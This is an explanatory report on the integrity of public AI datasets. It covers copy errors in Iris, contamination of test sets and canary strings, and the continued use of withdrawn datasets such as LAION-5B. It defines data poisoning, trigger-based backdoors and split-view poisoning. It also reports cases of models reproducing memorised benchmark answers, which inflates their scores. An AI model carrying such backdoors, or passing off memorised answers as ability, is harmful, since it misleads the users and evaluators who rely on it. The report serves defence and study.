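# Securing Widely Shared Public Datasets, and Whether to Exclude Data That Cannot Be Protected

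## What securing a public dataset means

A public dataset is a collection of examples that anyone may download and use to train or test an AI model. These datasets vary widely in size. The Iris dataset, from 1936, has 150 rows, each giving the species of one iris flower and the length and width of its petals and sepals. The nonprofit Common Crawl had gathered more than 250 billion web pages by 2025, according to Sherman (2025) in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*. Many developers use the same few collections, so a fault in one can affect models built by otherwise unconnected developers.

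The usual source for Iris is the Machine Learning Repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI), but there are many others. KEEL, a software project at the University of Granada, offers the UCI data in its own file format, along with copies already split into five or ten parts for testing. On a Technical University of Berlin site, *datasets-UCI iris* (phoyer, 2011) provides the data in seven file formats and lists its licence as "unknown (from Weka repository)", Weka being a machine-learning program. *The Iris Dataset*, posted by a user called curran on the code-sharing site GitHub, is another copy. A Rust programming library, whose source code appears on docs.rs, downloads Iris from curran's copy, although the comment above the address credits UCI.

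UCI can correct its own file, but it cannot recall or lock the other copies, and it has no way to find out who holds them. Some of the copies also differ from each other.

Training data are the examples from which a model learns. In Sherman's illustration, a developer trains an image-recognition model on photographs of cats and dogs. Test data are the examples used to measure the result, in this case photographs of cats and dogs that the model has not seen. Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to training data, or altering existing ones, to change how a model behaves. For example, an attacker might relabel a few hundred of the dogs as cats. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor might sort every ordinary photograph correctly but call any animal a cat when a small yellow square appears in the corner,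 so a test on ordinary photographs would not reveal the backdoor.

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people did to it. KEEL's note that it took Iris from UCI is a short but usable example, and "unknown (from Weka repository)" is a poor one. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. Changing one petal length in Iris from 1.4 to 1.5 would produce a hash that looks nothing like the old one. The Rust library's source code includes a SHA-256 hash of its Iris file. The hash has 64 characters, each one of 16 symbols, so there are 2^256 possible hashes. SHA-256 is designed to prevent anyone from constructing a second file with the same hash.

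Anyone who has that hash can check a download of the file in a fraction of a second, whichever server it came from. A match shows that the file is the one the library's author had. The hash cannot establish that file's provenance, so it does not show whether the author's file is the same as UCI's.

### Secrecy, availability and integrity

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, uses the US intelligence community's definition of data security, which is the ability to stop people from discovering, opening, using, modifying or destroying data without permission. The maker of a public dataset has already invited everyone to discover, open and use it within the terms of its licence, so securing it means stopping people from modifying or destroying it without permission.

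Security specialists usually sort such concerns under three aims: confidentiality, availability and integrity. Publication ends confidentiality, and encryption and access rules, which make up a large part of ordinary security advice, cannot restore it for Iris. Availability means that people who need the data can get it. Uncontrolled copying helps here, because if UCI's server failed, users could turn to Granada or GitHub and very little work would stop.

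A dataset has integrity if nobody has changed it without authorisation. No one can guarantee this for every copy of a widely shared dataset, because that would require control over strangers' computers, but each user can check their own copy. Securing that copy requires a reference copy, meaning the version of the dataset against which people check other copies. The user downloads the file, computes its hash and compares the result with the hash of the reference copy. If the two match, the user stores the file where few people can alter it, and repeats the check before each training run. Tampering with other people's copies does not harm a user who works this way. The NSA similarly recommends discarding any download that fails its hash check and aborting a training run if the stored data fails verification. Digital signatures and similarity fingerprints extend the method.

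Sherman points out that integrity controls on data from the internet catch changes somebody makes after collection, but miss data that was already poisonous when its author uploaded it. Provenance therefore matters too. For a university website with a public repository of test datasets, Sherman asks whether the university made the data or merely hosts it for others, whether outsiders can upload what they like, and who controls additions. Verifying every hash in the repository would not answer these questions.

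### Test sets and canary strings

Lost secrecy matters little for Iris as training data, but it matters a great deal for test data. Once questions and answers are online, a developer who collects web text for training may well collect them too, and the model can then recall answers it should have worked out. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key, so the score alone doesn't show which student reasoned.

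There is good evidence that this happens to leading models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public code repositories, each with a known human fix. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problems and their fixes, and had it question three other models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) over 15 turns to see what they remembered. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem's wording, for some of the tasks. In one case Gemini did this when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 could have given the answers away by accident, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks. The experiment does not measure how many points each model gained from memorization, but OpenAI judged the problem bad enough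 to stop reporting scores on the test.

In its February 2026 system card, a published account of how it tested Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that the model scored 99.79% on a 2025 school mathematics competition and adds that contamination may have inflated the score. Labeling a public file "test" also doesn't prevent anyone from deliberately training on it. In a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic states that it had trained that model on both the public training set and the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. The reported scores came from a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

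A canary string is an attempt to regain some of the control over a dataset that its maker gives up by publishing it. The maker of a test puts a unique sequence of characters in every file and asks people who discuss the test to include it too. Developers then search their training data for the sequence and remove any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, pioneered the practice, and other test makers copied it. The method depends on cooperation, because anyone can delete the string from a copy and any developer can choose not to search for it.

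Some developers evidently have not filtered out text containing the BIG-bench canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists five models that have reproduced the string, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, took Gemini's ability to recite it as a sign that Google had probably trained on a broad range of test data. That inference is shaky because the string also appears in blog posts that contain no test questions, and Google has confirmed that it does not filter on canary strings. It searches for the text of the questions instead.

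People disagree about which filter is better. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that a search for known questions misses online discussion of the answers and any test that Google did not think to include. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method catches questions wherever they appear, with or without a string. Both are partly right, because the two filters fail on different documents, and both writers would use them together. Rephrased questions can get past both filters. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which rephrased test items got past filters that look for matching word sequences, and training on them raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4.

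A canary string can also help detect leaks. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate when they act, has a 28-character string in its public repository and attaches the same string to every question in an unpublished private set. Its maintainers search each model's output for an exact match, then for a near match, which they score as 1 − d/n, where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one piece of text into the other and n is the length of the longer one. If a model outputs the string although its developers never had access to the repository, the maintainers conclude that the private set has leaked. But lack of access would be hard to establish, because the repository is public and its contents can be copied elsewhere. A separate string for the private questions would give clearer evidence of a leak.

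Keeping the questions unpublished is more reliable. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in August in which outside organisations test one of its models on confidential questions inside a cryptographic "box", so that the developer never sees them. But Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways in which answers reach a model, and hiding the test prevents only one of them, the presence of the questions themselves in training data. The model may still have trained on the documents the questions came from, on later reports of an outcome it is supposed to predict, or on so many similar questions that it has learned the pattern, or it may look up the answer during the test.

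### Three kinds of public data

How much a user can verify depends on the form in which a dataset comes.

The simplest case is a fixed file with a reference copy. Iris fits this case once users settle on which version is the reference, because they can then compare hashes to check that their copy is identical. A stored snapshot of a website also counts as a fixed file once its publisher releases it with a hash, but the hash can't be used to check what happened to the data earlier. An attacker can exploit this by altering an editable site such as Wikipedia just before someone takes the snapshot, which is known as frontrunning poisoning.

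Other datasets are lists of web addresses. The NSA discusses one of these, LAION-2B, a collection of links to images with captions. Users get the list from its maker, then fetch the images from many unrelated websites. A hash of the list confirms that the addresses are unchanged, but not that the images are. Anyone who buys an expired web domain can put a new image at an old address. Changing content after the dataset's maker has checked it is called split-view poisoning. The NSA's remedy is for the maker to record a hash of every item and for users to discard any that don't match. This makes a list of addresses nearly as checkable as a fixed file, but an image fails the check even if its owner only resized it.

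Live web pages have no approved original from which to compute a hash. A news site changes all day for legitimate reasons, so a difference between two visits is not evidence of tampering. The NSA suggests relying on agreement between websites. For example, a developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. This makes an attack harder because the attacker would have to poison many of them, but the developer would also discard sound data that appears on only one.

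### Two policies of exclusion

One response to data that cannot be protected is to exclude it, which can mean either of two policies. Exclusion from training means not training on that data. Exclusion from protection means limiting security effort to data that can be protected.

Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on its own support records and on several million live web pages. Under exclusion from training, its engineers must find the web pages and remove them from the training data. Under exclusion from protection, the pages stay in the training data unscreened, and the engineers work on protecting the support records instead. A company could adopt both policies, but the pages would then be removed and would not need protection.

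The NSA guidance contains something close to each idea. It advises organisations that lack the resources to vet web-crawled datasets not to use them for now, which is a conditional form of exclusion from training. It also describes its focus as "sensitive, proprietary, or mission critical data", which leans towards exclusion from protection. That description only sets an emphasis, however, and the guidance also discusses the risks of web data at some length.

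Both policies also depend on what "cannot be protected" means. If it means that nobody can control every copy, it applies to Iris and every other widely shared dataset. If it means that users cannot verify their own copies, it applies to live web pages but not to Iris, and to a list of web addresses only if its maker did not record the hashes.

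## The Iris dataset and its conflicting copies

Users can check a copy of Iris only after they agree which version is the reference, and until the late 1990s few seem to have known there was more than one.

The American botanist Edgar Anderson gathered the measurements in the 1930s. He picked *Iris setosa* and *Iris versicolor* in one pasture on Quebec's Gaspé Peninsula on a single day, according to a passage by Anderson quoted in Wikipedia's *Iris flower data set*. The third species, *Iris virginica*, came from a different colony. Anderson wrote two papers about the flowers, but neither contains the full table. The British statistician Ronald Fisher was the first to publish it, in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936), as Mardia (2023) explains in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*.

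The table covers 50 flowers of each species. Its 600 measurements are in centimetres, and each row usually lists one flower's sepal length, sepal width, petal length and petal width, in that order. (An iris's sepals are the three outer parts that usually hang down.) Setosa is easy to pick out because its petals average 1.462 cm in length, against 4.260 cm for versicolor and 5.552 cm for virginica. The measurements of the other two species overlap.

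Fisher used the flowers to demonstrate a new method, which combines a flower's four measurements into one score, X = λ1x1 + λ2x2 + λ3x3 + λ4x4. He chose the weights, λ1 to λ4, that put two species' average scores as far apart as possible relative to the spread of scores within each species. Statisticians later extended the method to three species at once. Mardia applied that version to all 150 flowers, and it classified 148 correctly. The two errors were flowers 73 and 84, both versicolor.

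Michael Marshall donated a digital copy of Fisher's table to UCI in July 1988. UCI's description file, *Iris Plants Database* (1988), lists Fisher as creator and Marshall as donor, but does not record what happened to the table in the 52 years between Fisher's publication and Marshall's donation.

### The errors that Bezdek and colleagues found

*Will the Real Iris Data Please Stand Up* (Bezdek, Keller and colleagues, 1999) is a two-page note by five specialists in pattern recognition who noticed, while preparing another paper, that two published versions of Iris disagreed. Flower 90, a versicolor, has a petal length of 4 cm in Fisher's table and in a textbook by Johnson and Wichern, but 5 cm in a textbook by Chien.

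On September 7, 1998, "out of curiosity", Bezdek and colleagues also downloaded UCI's file and compared it with Fisher's table. The file had three wrong values in two setosa rows. The table below shows these errors in bold, along with a fourth discrepancy that they did not discuss, in Wikipedia's table.

| Row | Species | Fisher's values | Conflicting values | Where the conflict appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
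| 35 | setosa | 4.9, 3.1, 1.5, 0.2 | 4.9, 3.1, 1.5, **0.1** | UCI |
| 38 | setosa | 4.9, 3.6, 1.4, 0.1 | 4.9, **3.1**, **1.5**, 0.1 | UCI |
| 90 | versicolor | 5.5, 2.5, 4.0, 1.3 | 5.5, 2.5, **5.0**, 1.3 | Chien's textbook |
| 5 | setosa | 5.0, 3.6, 1.4, 0.2 | 5.0, 3.6, 1.4, **0.3** | Wikipedia |

UCI's two wrong rows are identical to each other and to row 10, which is correct. That looks more like a copying mistake than tampering, though there is no record of how it happened. The mistake also changes how many rows are left after deleting duplicates. Fisher's table has one repeated pair, flowers 102 and 143, so it is left with 149 rows, while UCI's file is left with 147.

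Bezdek and colleagues knew of several papers that used another version, in which someone had multiplied every value by ten to get whole numbers. The papers discussed this version as if it were the ordinary Iris data.

They estimated that researchers had used Iris in perhaps a thousand papers, often to compare one method with another. Some of those comparisons may have tested the methods on different versions of the data. Four of the five were also writing a book at the time, and tried to find out which version had been used in the published results they discussed. This was nearly impossible, so they wrote "Iris (?)" where they were unsure.

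### What the main sources provide now

Bezdek and colleagues trusted UCI to fix its file once they had pointed out the errors. UCI instead added a warning and left the data uncorrected. A line in its description file records that C. Blake added the "discrepency information" on September 21, without giving the year, and the warning credits Steve Chadwick with finding the errors. The same warning, with the right values for both rows, was still on UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Iris* page in May 2026. Leaving the data unchanged has some merit, because many published results rest on the old numbers and a silent correction would make them harder to reproduce. But the warning only helps people who read the description.

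The developers of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library for Python, corrected their copy. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.load_iris* page, they fixed two wrong data points in version 0.20, and the library's Iris now matches the copy in the statistics language R but not UCI's. As a result, the same line of code loads different data depending on which version of the library is installed. The description that accompanies the corrected data, in Debian's *iris.rst*, still lists an average sepal width of 3.05 cm and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.43. Those figures come from the old rows, and Fisher's values give 3.06 and 0.44.

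The *iris_data* function in mlxtend, another Python library, loads UCI's version by default and Fisher's on request. The library's documentation lists the errors in rows 34 and 37 because Python counts from zero. Anyone who used UCI's row numbers in Python without adjusting them would alter two correct rows and leave the errors in place.

A copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, came from UCI through another site, Kaggle. Rows 35 and 38 are wrong in this copy, although the description beneath them gives the correct values. The page recorded 6,428 downloads in a month.

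OpenML's *iris* (2014), the main Iris entry on a platform where researchers share datasets and test results, has no such warning. The entry names UCI as its source, and its summary statistics confirm that it contains the same errors. It gives the smallest and largest standard deviations among the four measurements as 0.43 and 1.76, which fit UCI's rows, whereas Fisher's would give 0.44 and 1.77. DataHub's *Iris Plants Database* was copied from OpenML. A version in Weka's format on a University of Southern California server, also titled *Iris Plants Database*, has both wrong rows and no warning. Its description otherwise matches UCI's almost word for word, so someone probably copied it before UCI added the warning.

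Some other versions differ on purpose. *The DISCRIM Procedure*, part of the manual for the SAS statistics package, gives the measurements in millimetres, which explains at least one version with values ten times larger. An R package listed on RDocumentation has an "iris" with only versicolor and virginica, omitting setosa as too easy to classify. On OpenML, a 2019 entry called *iris* has sepal width and petal length as the prediction targets instead of species.

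None of these is an error, but mixing them can do more damage than UCI's three wrong values. In a teaching copy, Random Services' *Fisher's Iris Data*, the code 1 means virginica and 2 means versicolor. Scikit-learn reverses these two codes. If a model were trained on one copy and scored against the other, nearly all the versicolor and virginica flowers, about 100 of the 150, would be marked wrong, even after matching the units and column order.

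### What the wrong values change

UCI's errors have almost no effect on results. The largest is in row 38, where the sepal width is given as 3.1 cm instead of 3.6 cm. This lowers the average sepal width of the 50 setosa flowers by 0.01 cm, from 3.428 to 3.418. The other two errors each change an average by 0.002 cm.

A simple classifier shows why the discrepancies hardly reduce accuracy. It assigns each flower to the species with the nearest average petal length, so the boundary between setosa (average 1.462 cm) and versicolor (average 4.260 cm) is about 2.86 cm. Row 38 has a petal length of 1.4 cm in Fisher's table and 1.5 cm in UCI's, both far below the boundary.

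Chien's error in row 90, however, makes the same classifier get a flower wrong. The classifier puts the boundary between versicolor and virginica at about 4.91 cm, or 4.92 cm with the error included, so changing Fisher's value of 4 cm to Chien's 5 cm moves flower 90 from the versicolor side to the virginica side. One flower is only 0.67% of the dataset, but good methods make so few mistakes that one flower can change which of them looks better. Even when Mardia made the task harder by using only the two sepal measurements, Fisher's rule got 117 flowers right, a classification tree 119 and a third method 120. Mardia also quotes Shinmura's 2016 verdict that researchers should stop evaluating methods on Iris because the differences between methods are so small.

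Multiplying every measurement by ten doesn't change the order of the flowers, so the simple classifier above would give the same answers. Methods that use a fixed distance are more sensitive. One of Mardia's, a kernel classifier, labels a flower according to the known flowers near it, and a setting of 0.15 determines how near they must be to count for much. Measurements in centimetres go up in steps of 0.1, so this setting takes in flowers a step or two away. In millimetres the steps are 1, and the same setting would give weight to almost nothing but exact matches.

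### Deciding which copy is right

A hash check would catch all of these changes, even those too small to show up in an accuracy score. It would also flag many harmless differences. The Hugging Face copy has an extra column that numbers the flowers, and the University of Southern California file opens with a long block of comments, so their hashes would differ even if every measurement agreed.

A hash mismatch also does not show which copy is right. OpenML publishes a hash of its Iris file, made with an older method called MD5. If a download matches the hash, the user can be fairly confident that it is OpenML's file, but that file contains wrong rows, and a copy with those rows corrected would fail the check.

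Averages are a cruder test, but people can compare them across file formats. Mardia gives setosa's average petal width as 0.246 cm. UCI's copy averages 0.244 because of the error in row 35. Wikipedia's table averages 0.248 because row 5 has 0.3 instead of 0.2, an error that has been there since at least May 2024. A file with both errors would pass the test, because they would cancel out and leave the average at 0.246.

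Counting how many copies agree would be worse than either test. The versions on Hugging Face, OpenML, DataHub and the University of Southern California server all descend from UCI's, so their agreement shows only what UCI's file contained. The NSA's idea of trusting web data when many sites agree on it has the same problem whenever the sites have copied from each other.

A better way to settle the matter for Iris is to look at the table Fisher printed in 1936. Libraries have held the journal for decades, and nobody could alter all the paper copies. Rothamsted Research, an agricultural institute in England, also offers the paper as a free download. Bezdek and colleagues recommended going back to the original. They were wary even of their own reprint, and wrote "we hope" when presenting it as Fisher's data.

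A printed reference copy also has drawbacks. Someone has to type in the numbers or compare them by eye, and may make new mistakes. The printed table shows only what Fisher published, not whether he transcribed Anderson's measurements correctly. His transcription can't be checked against Anderson's two papers because they lack the full data.

### Wide use and low stakes

Iris is one of the most widely used datasets. *Palmer Archipelago Penguins Data in the palmerpenguins R Package* (2022), which offers penguin measurements as an alternative for teachers, attributes the popularity of Iris to its manageable size and well-behaved numbers, which make it suitable for introducing everything from simple charts to machine learning. Iris comes with R and scikit-learn, so beginners don't have to download it. OpenML lists almost 8,000 runs on its 2014 Iris entry, 4,443 of them on a single task.

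It is hard to see what an attacker would gain from altering a copy of Iris. Suppose someone swapped the names versicolor and virginica throughout it. A student who trained and tested a model on that copy would get the same accuracy as with a correct one, because the test flowers would have the wrong names too. The model would misname nearly every versicolor and virginica it was later given, but the student would probably hand in the exercise and never use the model again. A backdoor would also be pointless unless somebody relied on the model's answers.

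Botanists did not rely on such answers even in 1936. On his blog notstatschat (2016), the statistician Thomas Lumley concludes from Anderson's and Fisher's papers that botanists don't need accurate measurements to tell these species apart in the wild and can't get them from preserved specimens. The measurements could, however, test an idea about ancestry. Anderson thought that versicolor had arisen from a cross between the other two species, with virginica contributing twice as much as setosa. If so, versicolor's average should lie two thirds of the way from setosa's to virginica's. The predicted average petal length is (1.462 + 2 × 5.552)/3 = 4.19 cm, and the measured average is 4.26 cm. Geneticists have since confirmed the hybrid origin from the plants' DNA, so botanists no longer need the table for that either.

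A researcher who wanted a favourite method to rank first would have a more believable motive for altering the data. Moving one flower across a boundary, as Chien's error does, could change a ranking, and Bezdek and colleagues found that readers could seldom tell which version of the data a paper had used. The result would be a misleading comparison in a journal, which is worth preventing but would not justify an expensive security programme.

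The number of models that use a dataset is therefore, by itself, a poor measure of how much harm a bad copy can do. The harm also depends on which copy is bad, since an altered file inside scikit-learn would reach far more people than an altered table on one lecturer's website. Above all, it depends on what people do with the models. A collection of medical scans that one hospital used to train one diagnostic model would have a tiny fraction of Iris's users, but a few wrong labels in it could injure someone.

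Iris is more worrying as evidence of how long a bad value can last. Bezdek and colleagues came across UCI's errors ten years after Marshall donated the data, even though a person can read the whole table in a few minutes. Copies without a warning are still online. Someone who altered three values in a million-row dataset would be more likely to go unnoticed, and there would usually be no printed original to check against.

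## Datasets that stayed in use after withdrawal

The errors in Iris are so harmless that UCI could leave them in place and add a warning. Some other datasets had problems serious enough that their makers withdrew them entirely. The use of these datasets after withdrawal is a fair test of whether anyone can recall bad data once copies have spread.

### How much use continued

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced the use of three collections of pictures of people. DukeMTMC was video from cameras on Duke University's campus, which researchers used to test programs that follow people from one camera to the next. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M held millions of photographs of supposed celebrities, many of them fairly ordinary people. In 2019 critics reported that the people in both datasets had not consented and that companies tied to mass surveillance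 were using the pictures in research, and the makers took both down that year. The third collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, contains news photographs and dates from 2007. Nobody withdrew it, and the team included it because of its longer history.

The team found more than 10,000 papers that cited any of the three datasets or a known derivative, meaning a dataset made by copying, filtering or relabelling another. Peng read a sample of 946 to determine which data each had used. The table shows the uses of the two withdrawn datasets in sampled papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals.

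| Dataset | Uses in 2020 | Original data | Derivative datasets | Models already trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC | 73 | 1 | 72 | 0 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 54 | 11 | 17 | 26 |

The sample included about a fifth of the papers on these two datasets, so the total for 2020 was probably above 600. An earlier blog post by the same team, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and were published after its withdrawal. At least 116 of them used derivative datasets. The post dates the withdrawal to June 2019, while the later paper dates it to April.

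Some of these researchers may have started work before the withdrawals or never heard of them, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. The withdrawals were easy to miss. Duke's page stopped working, and one of the dataset's creators apologised in the student newspaper. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". Neither asked anyone to stop using the data. The makers of Tiny Images, another withdrawn collection, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Dataset makers still had no standard procedure for withdrawals in 2024, according to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024).

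Some evidence suggests that use later fell. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four projects on GitHub using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. But the search used the dataset's original name, and much of the surviving data goes by other names.

### How the data survives

The simplest way for a withdrawn dataset to stay in use is through a mirror, a full copy on someone else's site. After Microsoft deleted MS-Celeb-1M, Peng and colleagues found it on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, and on the Internet Archive. But a Reddit user who wanted the original had rejected a copy on Academic Torrents because its images were already cropped or aligned. By then, Microsoft's site had only filler text, so a downloader could not check a mirror against an official copy.

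DukeMTMC was used far more through derivative datasets than directly. The most popular derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, contains images of individual people cropped from the campus video, for testing whether a program recognises the same person in different cameras. It accounts for 63 of the 73 uses in the 2020 sample, and it stayed online after the original was withdrawn. In 2021 the images of another derivative, Occluded-DukeMTMC, were no longer available, but a script was still available for rebuilding them from DukeMTMC-ReID.

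Researchers were still testing on DukeMTMC-ReID seven years after its withdrawal, so a delay in hearing about the withdrawal can't fully explain the continued use. *From Calibration to Refinement* (February 2026) described the dataset as not public but still used it. *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (November 2026) listed it among three "widely used" datasets. The image counts in the February paper add up to 36,411, the same total as in the November paper. Both groups therefore probably had the same set of files, though matching counts don't rule out altered images.

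*Vision-Language Attribute Disentanglement and Reinforcement for Lifelong Person Re-Identification* (2026) replaced DukeMTMC-ReID in its main tests because of the withdrawal. Its supplement still included a comparison on the old benchmark, because the makers of several closed-source methods had published scores only on that benchmark.

MS-Celeb-1M has also stayed in use through its derivatives. *FunFace* (2026) describes face-recognition models trained on two of them, MS1MV2 and MS1MV3, which it calls commonly used datasets. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) examined the 5.18 million images in MS1MV3. Removing near-identical images shrank the dataset by 15%, and a model trained on the rest was slightly more accurate than one trained on the full set (97.27% against 97.20%). In their abstract and introduction, they credit MS-Celeb-1M with an important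 role in face recognition but do not mention its withdrawal. They also plan to release their lists of training images, which would give other researchers another version to train on.

Nobody could find these cropped or filtered versions by searching for the hash of the original download.

A withdrawn dataset can also go on affecting people through models already trained on it, because deleting the data does not change those models. Stability AI researchers trained the earliest versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on LAION-Aesthetics, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). LAION-Aesthetics is a selection from LAION-5B, in which the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, later found links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Observatory recommended ending the distribution of models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, according to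 PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The article adds that the company Runway had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Other users have since uploaded copies there, one labeled a "mirror" of Runway's page and another an "archival re-upload".

### The LAION-5B recall

LAION-5B was a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. On December 19, 2023, the Stanford report *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) disclosed that the list included 1,008 links to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse images. LAION, the German nonprofit that made the list, took it down the same day, along with every derivative it could reach.

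LAION relied on public announcements to reach people who already had copies. In its notice that day, LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary and pointed out that European data protection law required the immediate deletion of abuse images. LAION later wrote that it had also urged all users to delete the dataset or remove the suspect links themselves. According to Fortune (2023), Stanford advised anyone with a training set built from LAION-5B to delete it or "work with intermediaries to clean the material".

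Cleaning was difficult at that stage because only about one in 5.8 million links was bad, and nobody could responsibly publish a list that would have served as a directory of illegal images. People who had downloaded the pictures, rather than only the links, were in a worse position. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone with the full dataset "absolutely" had abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary measures to keep it out.

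The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on August 30, 2024. LAION's staff removed the links without opening any of them (LAION, 2024). Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and their web addresses, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION compared these with the hashes of the images in its own dataset and found 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008. It estimates that most of the others were already dead. LAION had computed its own image hashes in early 2023 to defend against split-view poisoning, following a study by Carlini and colleagues.

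Besides the 2,236 links, LAION removed 399 that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing private information about children. It then used an automatic score for unsafe content to cut about 65 million entries from one version of the new list and 176 million from a stricter one. These removals don't account for the whole decrease, because the new total of 5.53 billion is about 320 million below the original.

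The extra deletions let the holder of an old copy clean it safely. The holder compares the copy with the new list and deletes every entry that the new list lacks. Even with the smaller set of deletions, only about one deleted entry in 29,000 is a suspected abuse link, so the comparison does not reveal which entries are suspect. This works only if the holder hears about the new list and still has the old one with its links intact.

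Some developers have used the cleaned version of LAION-5B. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 103.8 million images, partly from the English section of LAION-5B. They kept only the LAION images that also appeared in the stricter cleaned version, a step that removed 1.29 million images. The dataset in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) also started from the cleaned list.

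In other cases it is hard to tell which version of a dataset was used. The image generator in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) was trained partly on "LAION-2B", for which the paper cites LAION's 2022 article about the original. Its developers filtered out sexual content and poor-quality images, but their description of the data does not specify whether they began with the original list or the cleaned one. The licence doesn't settle the question, because the paper gives it as MIT, whereas Aubin and colleagues give CC-BY-4.0 and LAION released the cleaned list under Apache 2.0. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* describes LAION-Aesthetics as widely used in 2026 but does not specify which version people have. There seems to be no count of LAION-5B's later use comparable to the one for DukeMTMC.

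LAION now asks people for their affiliation before they download, which could help it contact them next time. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of fake and real videos, plans to go further by recording every recipient, numbering each release, and notifying recipients when a participant withdraws. The terms of use then require recipients to delete that person's data. The paper acknowledges that "distributed copies cannot be recalled", so the plan still depends on recipients complying.

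### Recalling poisoned data

Suppose a dataset's maker discovers that someone slipped 300 harmful images into one release, and publishes the images' hashes. A developer who kept a hash of every training image, and a record of which model each set was used to train, could identify the affected models the same day. If the developer had recorded only the dataset's name, they would not know whether they had used the bad release, and would have to either retrain at great expense or keep using models that might be affected.

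Researchers often record too little to identify the dataset they used. Peng and colleagues tried to identify the datasets behind 446 citations and failed in 42 cases. In a sample of 60 papers, only six gave a web address or other directions to the data. Government guidance recommends better records. Keeping them costs little compared with training a large model, but nobody can reliably create them after the old files are gone.

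A correction can also fail to reach people who use the data because the data is copied without it. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimates that one public training collection contains about 12,200 retracted scientific papers, 79% of them with no mention of the retraction. An AI model did most of the checking, so the figures are uncertain.

DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and LAION-5B were withdrawn for ethical or legal reasons. Sabotage would be easier to deal with in some ways. Researchers probably keep using DukeMTMC-ReID because it still works as a test. If they learned that it contained a backdoor, they would have a selfish reason to stop. The dataset's maker could also publish an exact list of the poisoned images, if they were otherwise legal, instead of hiding a few bad links among millions of harmless ones. Continued use after a well-publicised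 poisoning might therefore be lower than Peng and colleagues' figures suggest, at least among people who knew that their derivative came from the poisoned dataset.

Poisoned images would be harder to find, though. LAION could match its images against millions of known hashes, but no such list exists for harmful images that an attacker has just made. Derivatives would also need separate checks. A campus photograph taken without its subject's consent still lacks that consent after cropping, but cropping might or might not remove a backdoor's trigger from the corner of the picture. Similarly, a new set of labels could either correct an attacker's false ones or copy them.

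Withdrawal can make poisoning easier. After DukeMTMC disappeared, people asked on Reddit whether anyone still had it. A stranger could have replied with an altered copy, and the recipient would have had little to check it against because the official page was gone. A maker who withdraws a dataset can reduce this risk by keeping its page online with the reason for the withdrawal, a request to stop using the data, and the hashes of every release.

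## LAION, Wikipedia and the crawled web

Publishing the hashes of a release protects only what the release contains, and many large image datasets are released without the images. LAION-5B was a list of links with captions, and so is the cleaned version that LAION published in 2024. Users must download the pictures themselves from millions of websites, and some of the pictures will have changed since the dataset's maker looked at them.

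### Why makers publish links

One reason is that the images behind LAION-5B total several hundred terabytes, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). In slides for a talk about that paper, Carlini (2023) answered "you don't" to his own question of how to distribute a dataset with five billion images.

Copyright and privacy are also reasons to publish links, since the maker of a dataset then does not have to republish the photographs. LAION's *Questions, answered* describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet". LAION's staff downloaded the pictures to measure how well they matched their captions, then discarded them. The makers of Incidents1M, a collection of pictures of disasters and accidents, also provide only links, because of copyright and bandwidth, according to *Theia* (2026). *Public Domain 12M* (2024)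 describes an exception, a collection whose maintainers store the images themselves, which they can do because they understand all of them to be in the public domain.

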